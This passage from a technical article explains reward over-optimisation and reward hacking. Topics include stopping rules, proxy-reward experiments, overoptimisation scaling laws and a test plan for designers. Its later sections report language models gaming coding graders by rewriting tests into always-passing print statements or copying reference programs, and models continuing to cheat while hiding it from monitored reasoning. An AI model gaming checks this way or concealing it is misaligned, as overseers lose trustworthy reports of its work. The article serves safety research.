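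### Random rewards and optimal policies

The 19.3% figure comes from a particular set of artificial problems. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has used the same view of achievable behaviour to prove theorems about power-seeking, likes the geometric insight but doubts that it is the full picture. He calls random rewards an extremely dubious assumption. Designers write a proxy with the true reward in mind, but two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so assuming random rewards makes drops in true reward look like the general case.

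Turner has the same doubt about assuming that agents follow the optimal policy for an approximate reward. The known limits on the loss are very weak in that case. He grants that a theory of partly trained agents may do better. He also thinks reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through the achievable set, so the results don't transfer directly.

The paper's authors don't seem to have replied publicly to these points. The experiment's design partly answers the first one, because proxies on a line between two random rewards include some that are close to the true reward. The account of deflection doesn't depend on random rewards. But we still don't know how often designers' own proxies cause true reward to drop, and the paper doesn't prove that training approximates steepest ascent. Its authors only expect that most algorithms roughly do.

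### Errors that do no harm

A result from April 2026 supports Turner's doubt about language models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the standard family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. Under these methods, an output's influence on training is proportional to its current probability. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a score that determines its probability, and the score changes at the rate

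$$\pi(y)\times\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) its reward and V the current average reward.

For example, suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and bad outputs with a reward of −1 make up the rest. The average reward is −0.08. The mediocre output's score grows at a rate of 0.44 and the best output's at 0.011, about 40 times more slowly. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output, where the gradient is almost zero, so it takes a long time to move to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

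An error in the proxy can prevent the delay. If the proxy gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the best output is the only one whose score grows. This proxy misjudges half of what the model writes, but training on it raises true return faster than training on the true reward does.

The paper also describes errors that make little difference. A wrong reward below the initial average usually has no effect on training, because outputs with such rewards don't gain probability, but it does matter if the output is one of the best. A wrong reward for a very rare output also has little effect, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the output's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With errors of up to 1 and features of length 1, guaranteeing that the policy stays within 1% of the right one requires an initial probability below about one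 in a million for one unit of training time, and below about 4 in 100 billion for two. This limit is probably much stricter than necessary, but a harmless error could still become harmful as training continues.

These theorems cover a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tried to predict which reward model would work best. They simulated the true reward with another reward model. Ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory usually improved the predictions, but the correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

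They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two constraints each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some other cases, partial rewards worked better. A plateau in true return during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a fall is coming. The agent may be stuck on mediocre behaviour, and changing the proxy could help more than stopping.

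### A rule for stopping

Designers who can measure true return cheaply can keep the checkpoint where it is highest. The stopping rule in Karwowski and colleagues is for designers who see only the proxy return, but who can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It applies their test for pairs of policies to successive checkpoints. Stop at the first checkpoint i for which

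$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where the reward on the right is the projected proxy. The left side is the rate at which proxy return rises per unit of distance. If the next step makes an angle α with the proxy, some possible true reward makes an angle of α + θ with the step. When that sum exceeds 90°, this reward would fall, and the inequality expresses the same condition. Until then, each step raises or preserves true return for every reward within θ of the proxy.

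For the courier we can again measure everything in the speed-care plane.

| w | Limit on the angle | Rate along the edge | Threshold | True return where the rule stops | True return without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.7° | 0.126 | 0.566 | 13.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.7° | 0.5 | 0.620 | 13.88 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 18.4° | 0.5 | 0.354 | 14 | 14 |

With w = 0.2, the true reward is exactly 33.7° from the proxy, and the rule stops training at the boundary, just before the true reward drops. With w = 0.5, the angle is only 18.4°, so the 33.7° limit is looser than necessary and the rule stops training too early. A limit of 18.4° would let the courier continue to B.

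The designer needs only a rough estimate of the angle. With w = 0.2, the courier stops at the boundary if the limit is above 7.1° and continues to C if it is lower. With w = 0.5, the threshold is 26.6°. It is more practical to calculate the angle at which the rule would stop at each bend, and then judge whether the true reward could be that far from the proxy.

The pseudocode in both the first and the published version of the paper reverses the inequality, so it continues training while the rate is at or below the threshold. A courier that followed the pseudocode with w = 0.2 would never leave the even mixture, because its initial rate of 1.02 is above the threshold of 0.566. The theorem and its corollary state the inequality correctly.

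How often designers save checkpoints also matters. With w = 0.2, proxy return rises by 4.64 between the start and the end over a distance of 7.38, a rate of 0.63, which passes the test. C is indeed better than the starting policy, with a true return of 10 instead of 9.2, but a designer who compares only those two policies misses the peak of 13.7 in between.

If the rate doesn't fall steadily, the rule may stop training at a poor point, but the steps before that point are still safe. If the limit on the angle is too low, the agent may lose as much as it would without the rule. The guarantee also covers only the expected return. When training stops early, the policy usually still chooses actions at random in many states, so single runs can go badly.

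### The best worst case

By the paper's Corollary 1, if the rate never rises during training, the rule picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-case true return. But the possible true rewards have no common zero, so the worst case depends on which policy we measure gains from.

The claim holds for the courier with w = 0.2 if we measure gains from the starting policy. For true rewards of the same length as the proxy, the worst-case gain is then 3.2 at the stopping point and 0.6 at C. If we measure from idling instead, C has the better worst case, 7.2 compared with 5.5, because some rewards within 33.7° of the proxy penalise care and C takes none. Measuring from the starting policy makes sense for a designer who wants to be sure that training has improved on it.

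The rule can choose only among the policies that training happens to pass through. Proposition 4 in Karwowski and colleagues drops this restriction and looks for the policy with the best worst case in the whole achievable set. If we again count from the starting policy, where the paper's formula counts from the origin, this means maximising

$$d_{\parallel}-\tan\theta\;d_{\perp}$$

where d∥ is how far the policy has moved in the proxy's direction and d⊥ is how far it has moved sideways. At 33.7° the tangent is 2/3, so each unit of sideways movement cancels two-thirds of a unit of progress.

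| Policy (w = 0.2) | Forwards | Sideways | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | 3.82 | 0 | 3.82 |
| B | 3.77 | 0.47 | 3.45 |
| C | 4.55 | 5.81 | 0.68 |

Here the stopping point is also the best point in the whole set. In larger problems the two can differ, because steepest ascent may leave the region that contains the point with the highest worst-case return. The worst-case return is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave and has no local maxima below the global one where an optimiser could get stuck. However, the paper's experiments test only the stopping rule.

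### What stopping costs

In the simulations, Karwowski and colleagues gave the rule the limit it needs, and it removed every drop in true return. It also lost a lot of true return by stopping too early. The results under maximal causal entropy were:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 44% | 44% |
| Grids with a safe path to the goal | 41% | 36% |
| Other grids | 29% | 21% |
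| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Random decision processes | 10% | 0.1% |

Boltzmann rationality gave similar figures, and the losses were smaller when the angle was small. The rule's losses varied widely, and in random decision processes they ranged from almost zero in a typical case to nearly total in the worst. In a few cases, mainly on grids with a safe path, stopping gave the agent much more true return.

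The average loss is high partly because drops are uncommon. In the roughly 80% of cases without a drop, the final policy was the best of the run, so stopping early could at best match it. For cases with a drop, a straight line fitted to the paper's data puts the break-even point at a normalised drop height of about 0.21. Below that height, stopping early lost more reward than it saved on average, and most drops were probably smaller than that. The line is a rough guide because it explains just 23% of the variation.

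For the courier with w = 0.5 and the loose limit, the rule's losses come from stopping before B. About 89% of the reward directions within 33.7° of the proxy would gain from moving on to B, and the rule gives up that gain to protect the other 11%. Many possible true rewards can start to fall at once, because a path on a polytope changes direction abruptly at each bend. With w = 0.2, about 39% of the directions would start to fall together. This differs from the paper's claim that almost surely only one possible true reward would fall just after the stopping point.

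For rewards of length 1, the true return at the stopping point is below the best possible by at most the diameter of the achievable set minus cos θ times the distance from the starting policy. With w = 0.2, this bound is 14.5 in the courier's usual units, which is more than the best true return of 14, while the actual loss is 0.3.

The rule suits situations where any decline in true return is unacceptable, such as when a bad policy can do irreversible damage. Judging by these simulations, a designer who cares about average performance would usually do better to train to the end.

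### Knowing the angle

In the simulations, the experimenters had written both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Designers can't do this, and for a learned reward, an angle estimated from the learning algorithm and the amount of data may be badly wrong. In the earlier example of the robot that covers its dirt sensor, the learned reward has a tiny average error on its training data, but its projected angle to the true reward is 62°. If the other steps in that data are half cleaning and half moving, comparing the two rewards on the data would give an estimate of about 4°.

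The projected angle weights every action in every state equally, however rare, but data come from the actions some policy takes. Proxies often fail on behaviour that was rare or didn't exist when people chose the proxy. For example, a bounty on dead snakes works until people start breeding snakes for the bounty. In reply to this objection, one of the paper's authors accepted that two rewards can seem close on realistic data and still be far apart by the projected angle. The author thinks the results are mainly useful for training methods that keep improving the estimate of the true reward.

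Later work starts from something designers can measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. People can estimate r by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour. To see how this limits the damage, we can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, then

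$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here the gains are differences in average reward per discounted step. χ² is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's visits.

For example, suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 1.8 and a χ² of 4 has a guaranteed true gain of 0.75. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2.2 and χ² to 9, the guaranteed true gain falls to 0.5, so the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

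This is closely related to the stopping rule. If we write r as cos θ, the guarantee is positive exactly when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds sin θ. The new test compares each policy with the base policy instead of the previous checkpoint, and its distance measure, χ², is large when a policy often does what the base policy rarely does. For the robot that always covers its sensor, r is 0.998 but χ² is 999. The formula then allows a loss of about one standard deviation, which matches the robot's actual loss. Here the correlation on ordinary data, though high, is therefore enough to warn the designer, as long as they can also measure how far behaviour has moved. But the formula gives no useful bound for a policy that does things the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

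*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) combines this idea with worst-case training, as in Proposition 4. Its method trains a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from a reference policy's, and uses it to estimate how the two differ. It then finds the worst reward consistent with the correlation and updates the policy against that reward. The method's guarantees depend on how accurate the discriminator's estimate is.

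### Improving the proxy during training

Designers can also use the stopping point to collect more information. Karwowski and colleagues propose an iterative scheme that starts with a rough proxy and a loose upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training pauses when the next step could lower some true reward within that limit. An expensive source, such as expert judgement, then provides a better proxy and a smaller limit, and training continues from the same policy.

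For the courier with w = 0.2, training would pause at the boundary with a true return of 13.7. Suppose people then rate more of its work and conclude that w should be 0.8, with an error of at most 10°. Moving back towards B now raises proxy return by 0.44 per unit of distance. This is above the new threshold of 0.22, so training resumes and ends at B, the best policy under the true reward.

The paper proves that the scheme always reaches the true optimum after a finite number of requests, provided that the limits are always valid and shrink to zero. The proof relies on the achievable set having finitely many faces, since a close enough proxy points the same way as the true reward, to within 90°, along all of them. (The pseudocode for this scheme also has a faulty condition, which compares a product of two vectors with an angle, so anyone who implements it should use the stopping inequality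 instead.)

The paper didn't test the scheme in experiments. In a large system, checking the condition is hard because it requires knowing the distance between occupancy measures. Estimating that distance from sample episodes may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. Expert ratings also have to cover the behaviour that the next stretch of training would produce. If people had rated only careful deliveries, their ratings would provide little information about what the courier gives up on the way to C.

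## How to test trained agents for sudden changes of behaviour

A designer can watch a training run to decide when to stop it, but will learn little about the next agent, which may have a bigger network, finer control or more training on the same proxy. Nobody can calculate the achievable set for large agents, so designers have to train a range of agents and look for changes in behaviour between them.

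### How greater ability causes a jump

When w is 0.5, the courier's best policy is B, with a proxy return of 11 and a true return of 14. Now suppose the courier can also drive recklessly, with a care score of −5 and a speed of t, which rises as the courier's driving improves. Reckless driving then has a proxy return of t − 2.5.

| t | Proxy return of reckless driving | Best under the proxy | Best proxy return | True return |
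|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | B | 11 | 14 |
| 13.4 | 10.9 | B | 11 | 14 |
| 13.6 | 11.1 | Reckless driving | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 13.5 | Reckless driving | 13.5 | 11 |
| 19 | 16.5 | Reckless driving | 16.5 | 14 |

The two policies tie on proxy return at t = 13.5, where true return falls from 14 to 8.5. The best proxy return stays at 11 until then and rises without a jump afterwards, by one point for each extra point of speed, so on a plot the courier seems to start improving again after a plateau.

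By t = 19, the extra speed has made up for the lost care. A designer who tested only couriers with t = 10 and t = 19 would measure a true return of 14 for both and miss the loss in between.

Greater ability doesn't have to cause a jump. Whether it does depends on which behaviour's proxy return grows faster. If B's speed rose along with t, for example, reckless driving would never have a higher proxy return than B.

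Training today's agent with a slightly lower weight w can sometimes show what a slightly better agent would do at the current weight. For example, reckless driving scores higher than B when t exceeds 8 + 11w, so a courier with t = 13 keeps to B at w = 0.5 but switches if w drops below about 0.45. The test works only if today's agent can find the bad option.

### Nine proxies in four environments

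Pan and colleagues ran the first experiment on this question. They built nine faulty proxies, of the three types described at the start, for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. In the main experiment they changed the width and depth of the agent's networks, which varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

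| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward falls as the model grows? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
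| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those falls were abrupt. In one of the four, the cars stop on the ramp. Stopping increases the proxy reward because the cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumber those trying to join it, no longer have to slow down to let anyone in.

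In the COVID environment, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep restrictions, which have five levels. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward covers public health and the economy, while the true reward also includes political cost. The larger model tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions that arrive before an outbreak is visible.

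Some readers will prefer the larger model's policy. Similarly, in the insulin case, larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. In both cases the true reward, as the researchers defined it, does fall, but the fall reflects a disagreement between two reasonable goals, so the stranded cars are a much clearer failure than either.

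The other kinds of ability were tested once each. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect. Longer training on Riverraid raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. The Riverraid test used a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement. This appears to be the same proxy that caused no trouble when only model size changed, so a proxy can pass a test of one kind of ability and fail a test of another.

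Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually agree would not have caught these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes, both for agents less than 1% of the way through training and for trained agents. The correlation was positive, and usually strong, in all but one of the environments they tested, but true reward still fell.

### Detecting a changed policy

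Since the drops came with little warning, Pan and colleagues also set a detection task. Given one trusted policy that people have checked, a detector must classify another policy as harmful or not without access to its true reward. The task uses 74 policies trained with networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled 38 of them problematic by comparing the policies' true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

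The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. They use two standard distances between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. The anomaly score is either the mean distance over an episode or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

The table gives the chance that a problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

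| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in too few places | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
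| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector does poorly on at least one task. The range works best for COVID, perhaps because tightening restrictions early takes only a few unusual decisions, which hardly affect a mean.

These numbers are also less precise than they look. The first task has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. The paper's other measure, the F1 score, combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that get flagged. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, the same as you'd get by flagging every policy.

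More fundamentally, these detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. An agent that merged more skilfully than the trusted one would also look unusual. People can use the scores to decide which agents to examine first, but they still have to examine them to judge whether they are harmful.

### Are the transitions really sharp?

The traffic and COVID experiments can't show whether the changes are true jumps. Ten model sizes spread evenly over a factor of 1,000 would each be about 2.2 times the one before, and a gradual change within one step would look like a jump. Pan and colleagues don't give the number of random seeds at each size, so luck in a single run may account for part of a drop.

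Averaging over many runs can make a jump between two behaviours look gradual. Suppose every trained controller either merges its cars or stops them, and the share that stops them rises steadily from 0 to 100% as the network grows tenfold. The average true return then falls smoothly, although no controller does anything in between. A plot of the individual runs would show two clusters.

The choice of metric can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If an exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed, raising the agent's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole exploit from 11% to 60%. A designer who counts only completed exploits sees a sharp rise, and has to log the separate steps to see the steady progress behind it. This is less of a concern for the cars on the ramp, since merging and stopping are different behaviours however we score them.

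### Smooth curves for learned rewards

In language models, the best-known measurements of over-optimisation show no jumps. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its score as the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model optimises such a score harder. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They also used this model to label the training data for smaller proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

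They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output probabilities and the initial model's. KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

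For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to lose everything. Neither has a cliff. With best-of-n, going 10% past the peak costs only 1% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000.

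The fall in true reward shows that the proxies' errors were more than independent, normally distributed noise. If the errors had been only noise of this kind, selecting for a high proxy score would have kept raising true reward, although part of the gain in score would have come from noise.

These results also differ from the traffic experiments in the effect of model size. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger model showed no sign of exploiting the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to show that size never matters.

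*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

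Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recently proposed one. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the data, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K reaches the logarithm, and the logarithm grows very slowly. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the useful KL divergence by at most about 6.2.

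Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward rose roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy, so we can't tell from their results what a model might discover during training.

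These curves are smooth probably for two reasons. First, each point is an average over many prompts, and different prompts can switch at different times. Second, best-of-n can choose only among responses the initial model already produces, and a trick with a probability of one in a million has about a 6% chance of appearing even once in 60,000 samples. The curves could therefore fail to show jumps on individual prompts, or tricks that only reinforcement learning would make common.

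### Sudden hacking in coding tasks

In experiments with programming tasks, an automatic grader runs the model's code and gives a reward if the code passes some tests. A flaw in the grader can let a model earn the full reward without solving the problem.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, planted such a flaw on purpose. They trained two language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the test function, though no prompt told them to. Training went through the same three stages with all five random seeds:

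- In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still checked the answer and the model's own code didn't pass them.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- From about step 25, responses replaced the tests with print statements that always pass, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training.

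The second stage ended sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could count in each update, and successful hacking began earlier when they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly, but the Llama model, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking.

In this case too little ability caused the switch. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports something similar. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to beat, so the team moved to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. That model still sometimes cheated by speeding up only the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library.

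These results don't contradict the courier example. A correct solution and a successful hack earn the same 3.5 points, so whichever succeeds more often is the better strategy under the proxy. For a model that solves 10% of its problems and has a hack that works 90% of the time, hacking is far better. If training or a larger model raised that 10% to 95%, honest work would be slightly better. Greater ability can make either strategy optimal, so a designer shouldn't assume the smaller model is safer.

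The largest and newest set of experiments is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 training runs of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In some runs the model could supply its own test function, and in others it could see example tests and hard-code the answers. *SimHack* defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the responses hack.

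Models that hacked more before training did not always reach onset earlier. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of responses sampled per problem, and chance. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training set-up to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same set-up, with an average error of 23.5%.

Their simulator did better. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, and it learns from earlier runs how each update changes them. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset of hacking for eight set-ups of the larger one with an error of 11.3%. They also used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier hacking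 than many alternatives did.

In all these runs the researchers knew which loophole to look for, but production training has loopholes that developers don't know about. Deng and colleagues cite reports, including Anthropic's 2025 paper on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, that training can find rare hacks and rapidly amplify them. They also cite an August 2026 Anthropic post for reports that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

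### Small changes to the reward

None of these experiments changes the reward slightly to see whether behaviour jumps, which is what the discontinuity theorems are about. Xu tried this on a model with 72 billion parameters that handles both text and images. Training used three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Xu trained three versions:

- Model 1 was the baseline.
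- Model 2 had a slightly modified safety reward model and was otherwise the same.
- Model 3 had the same reward models as Model 1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that people found hard to classify as safe or unsafe.

Models 2 and 3 performed quite differently from Model 1 on safety and human-values tests unlike the training data. Xu takes this as strong evidence that small changes in reward can cause large shifts in policy.

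The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. "Slightly" isn't a measurement, and comparing two reward functions can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change. Xu notes that random noise in training can make runs diverge, but there is no second copy of Model 1, trained with a different random seed, to show how much runs differ when only the seed changes. Removing 200 prompts changes the data as well as the balance between rewards, so Model 3 tests something broader than the theorems. Training also included a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, which the theorems about exact optima leave out.

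A better experiment would shrink the change to the reward step by step, as in the earlier test for telling jumps from gradual changes, and repeat the run several times at each size.

Most of the paper's other evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI models trained with a weak grader learned to tamper with tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. When researchers penalised signs of cheating in the models' written reasoning, some of the cheating continued but no longer showed there. In another, training for correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered the share of responses that met all of the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%.

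In both cases, models neglected or evaded what the reward didn't capture. Any theory in which training follows the reward would predict this, with or without discontinuities. The researchers changed the rewards by large or unknown amounts, so the cases don't test whether a tiny change can cause a large shift. Xu accepts that the size of the change in the cheating example is unknown, and calls similar results on mixing training data suggestive.

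### A new optimum or a late discovery?

A training curve can change suddenly even when the optimum hasn't, if the agent has only just found a behaviour that was already the best.

In the policy gradient model from Shang and colleagues' work, an output's influence on training is proportional to its probability. The model shows how abruptly behaviour can appear to change. Suppose a hack earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the hack starts with a probability of 0.1%.

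| Hacking rate | Training time | Share of the time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 452 | 89% |
| 1% to 10% | 47 | 9% |
| 10% to 50% | 7 | 1% |

Hacking stays below 1% for almost 90% of the time. It then becomes the dominant behaviour, even though the reward, the achievable set and the optimal policy have not changed.

In real training, whether a hack appears also depends on chance. With 16 responses per prompt, a hack with a probability of 0.1% appears for about 1.6% of prompts, and with 64 responses for about 6.2%. When it does appear, the update can be very large, because many systems now subtract the average reward for the same prompt from each response's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If only one of 16 responses succeeds, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1 for each success when half the responses succeed. *Kevin* gives this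 extra weight on rare successes as a reason why hacks spread when a model can't yet solve its tasks.

Late discovery probably explains most of the onsets in coding tasks. In Wu and Tang's runs, a print statement would have earned the full reward at step 0. Deng and colleagues changed the onset by changing the learning rate or the order of problems, neither of which affects which responses the grader rewards. A model can even discover a hack within its working memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three language models played a series of text games while keeping a record of the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hack, and once they had used it, they almost always did so again.

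The stranded cars may be another such case. A controller that always brakes does the same thing in every state, so even a tiny network can represent it, and the trusted controller for that task has a hidden layer of only four units. The small controllers may have been able to stop the cars but never learned that doing so would raise their proxy return. One could check this by setting a small controller to always brake and comparing its proxy return with the return from merging.

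The same check works for any sudden change. It is the first row of this table, and the others can support it.

| Test | If the optimum changed | If the agent made a late discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new behaviour under the old conditions | It earns less proxy return than the old behaviour | It earns more |
| Repeat the runs with other random seeds | The switch comes at about the same reward weight or level of ability | The timing varies widely |
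| Sample more responses in each update | The threshold stays about the same | The switch tends to come earlier |
| Continue training from the new behaviour under the old conditions | The agent usually goes back | The agent keeps the new behaviour |

The last test can mislead if the agent gets stuck, like the car that stayed on the worse side of the obstacle, so the scores are a better guide.

How far a designer can rely on a good test result depends on why the behaviour changes. If the optimum changes at a known weight or level of ability, the designer can keep a margin from that point. If the agent just hasn't found the hack yet, it may find it at any time in the next run. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid environments for language models, argues that hacking is a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models, and that better exploration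 alone may not fix it. If a hack earns the highest proxy return, better exploration would lead the agent to it sooner.

### A test plan

1. Train agents at the planned reward weights and at weights on both sides of them, at several model sizes up to the planned one, and save checkpoints throughout. If the agent will later get finer control or better sensors, vary those too. If a full grid costs too much, vary one thing at a time and then combine the settings closest to a change. For the courier, a small drop in w and a small rise in t can together cause a switch that neither causes alone.

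2. Repeat each setting with different random seeds and plot every run. If 30% of runs at some setting switch, five runs have a 17% chance of missing it and ten runs have a 3% chance. Where neighbouring settings produce different behaviour, add more settings between them.

3. Log the true reward at every checkpoint, using people or a slow but reliable measure on a sample of behaviour. Seeing at least one case of something that happens 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 random samples, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Add the samples with the highest proxy scores, where a profitable exploit is more likely to appear. Space the checkpoints closely. In Wu and Tang's runs the honest stage lasted about 15 steps, so someone who checked every 50 would have missed it.

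4. Count behaviours as well as scores, such as how often a car merges or how often a response edits the tests. Include failed attempts, because in the same runs they appeared about 25 steps before successful hacking took over. Compare each agent with a trusted one, using both the mean and the range of the distance between their actions. Language models also allow a check on internal activity. Wu and Tang took 60 pairs of sentences that differed in whether they expressed a shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's activations. Scoring responses along that direction ranked a hack above another response 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions such as verbosity. They tested this on two small models and one kind of hack, so it needs checking against known cases before anyone relies on it.

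5. When behaviour changes, score the new behaviour under the old settings. If it earns less proxy return there, look for the threshold between the two settings and stay well clear of it. If it earns more, the old settings were never safe, and the proxy or the loophole needs fixing before the next run.

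## How entropy and KL penalties soften the change

Tests won't find every threshold, but designers can add a regularisation term to the objective so that behaviour shifts gradually as the reward changes. This term penalises low randomness or distance from a reference policy.

### Rewarding randomness

The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest, at log n, when all n options are equally likely. Under entropy regularisation, which Karwowski and colleagues use in their simulations, the agent maximises its expected proxy return plus α times the entropy, where α is the temperature.

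Let uᵢ be the proxy return of the courier's i-th way of working. The objective then rearranges to

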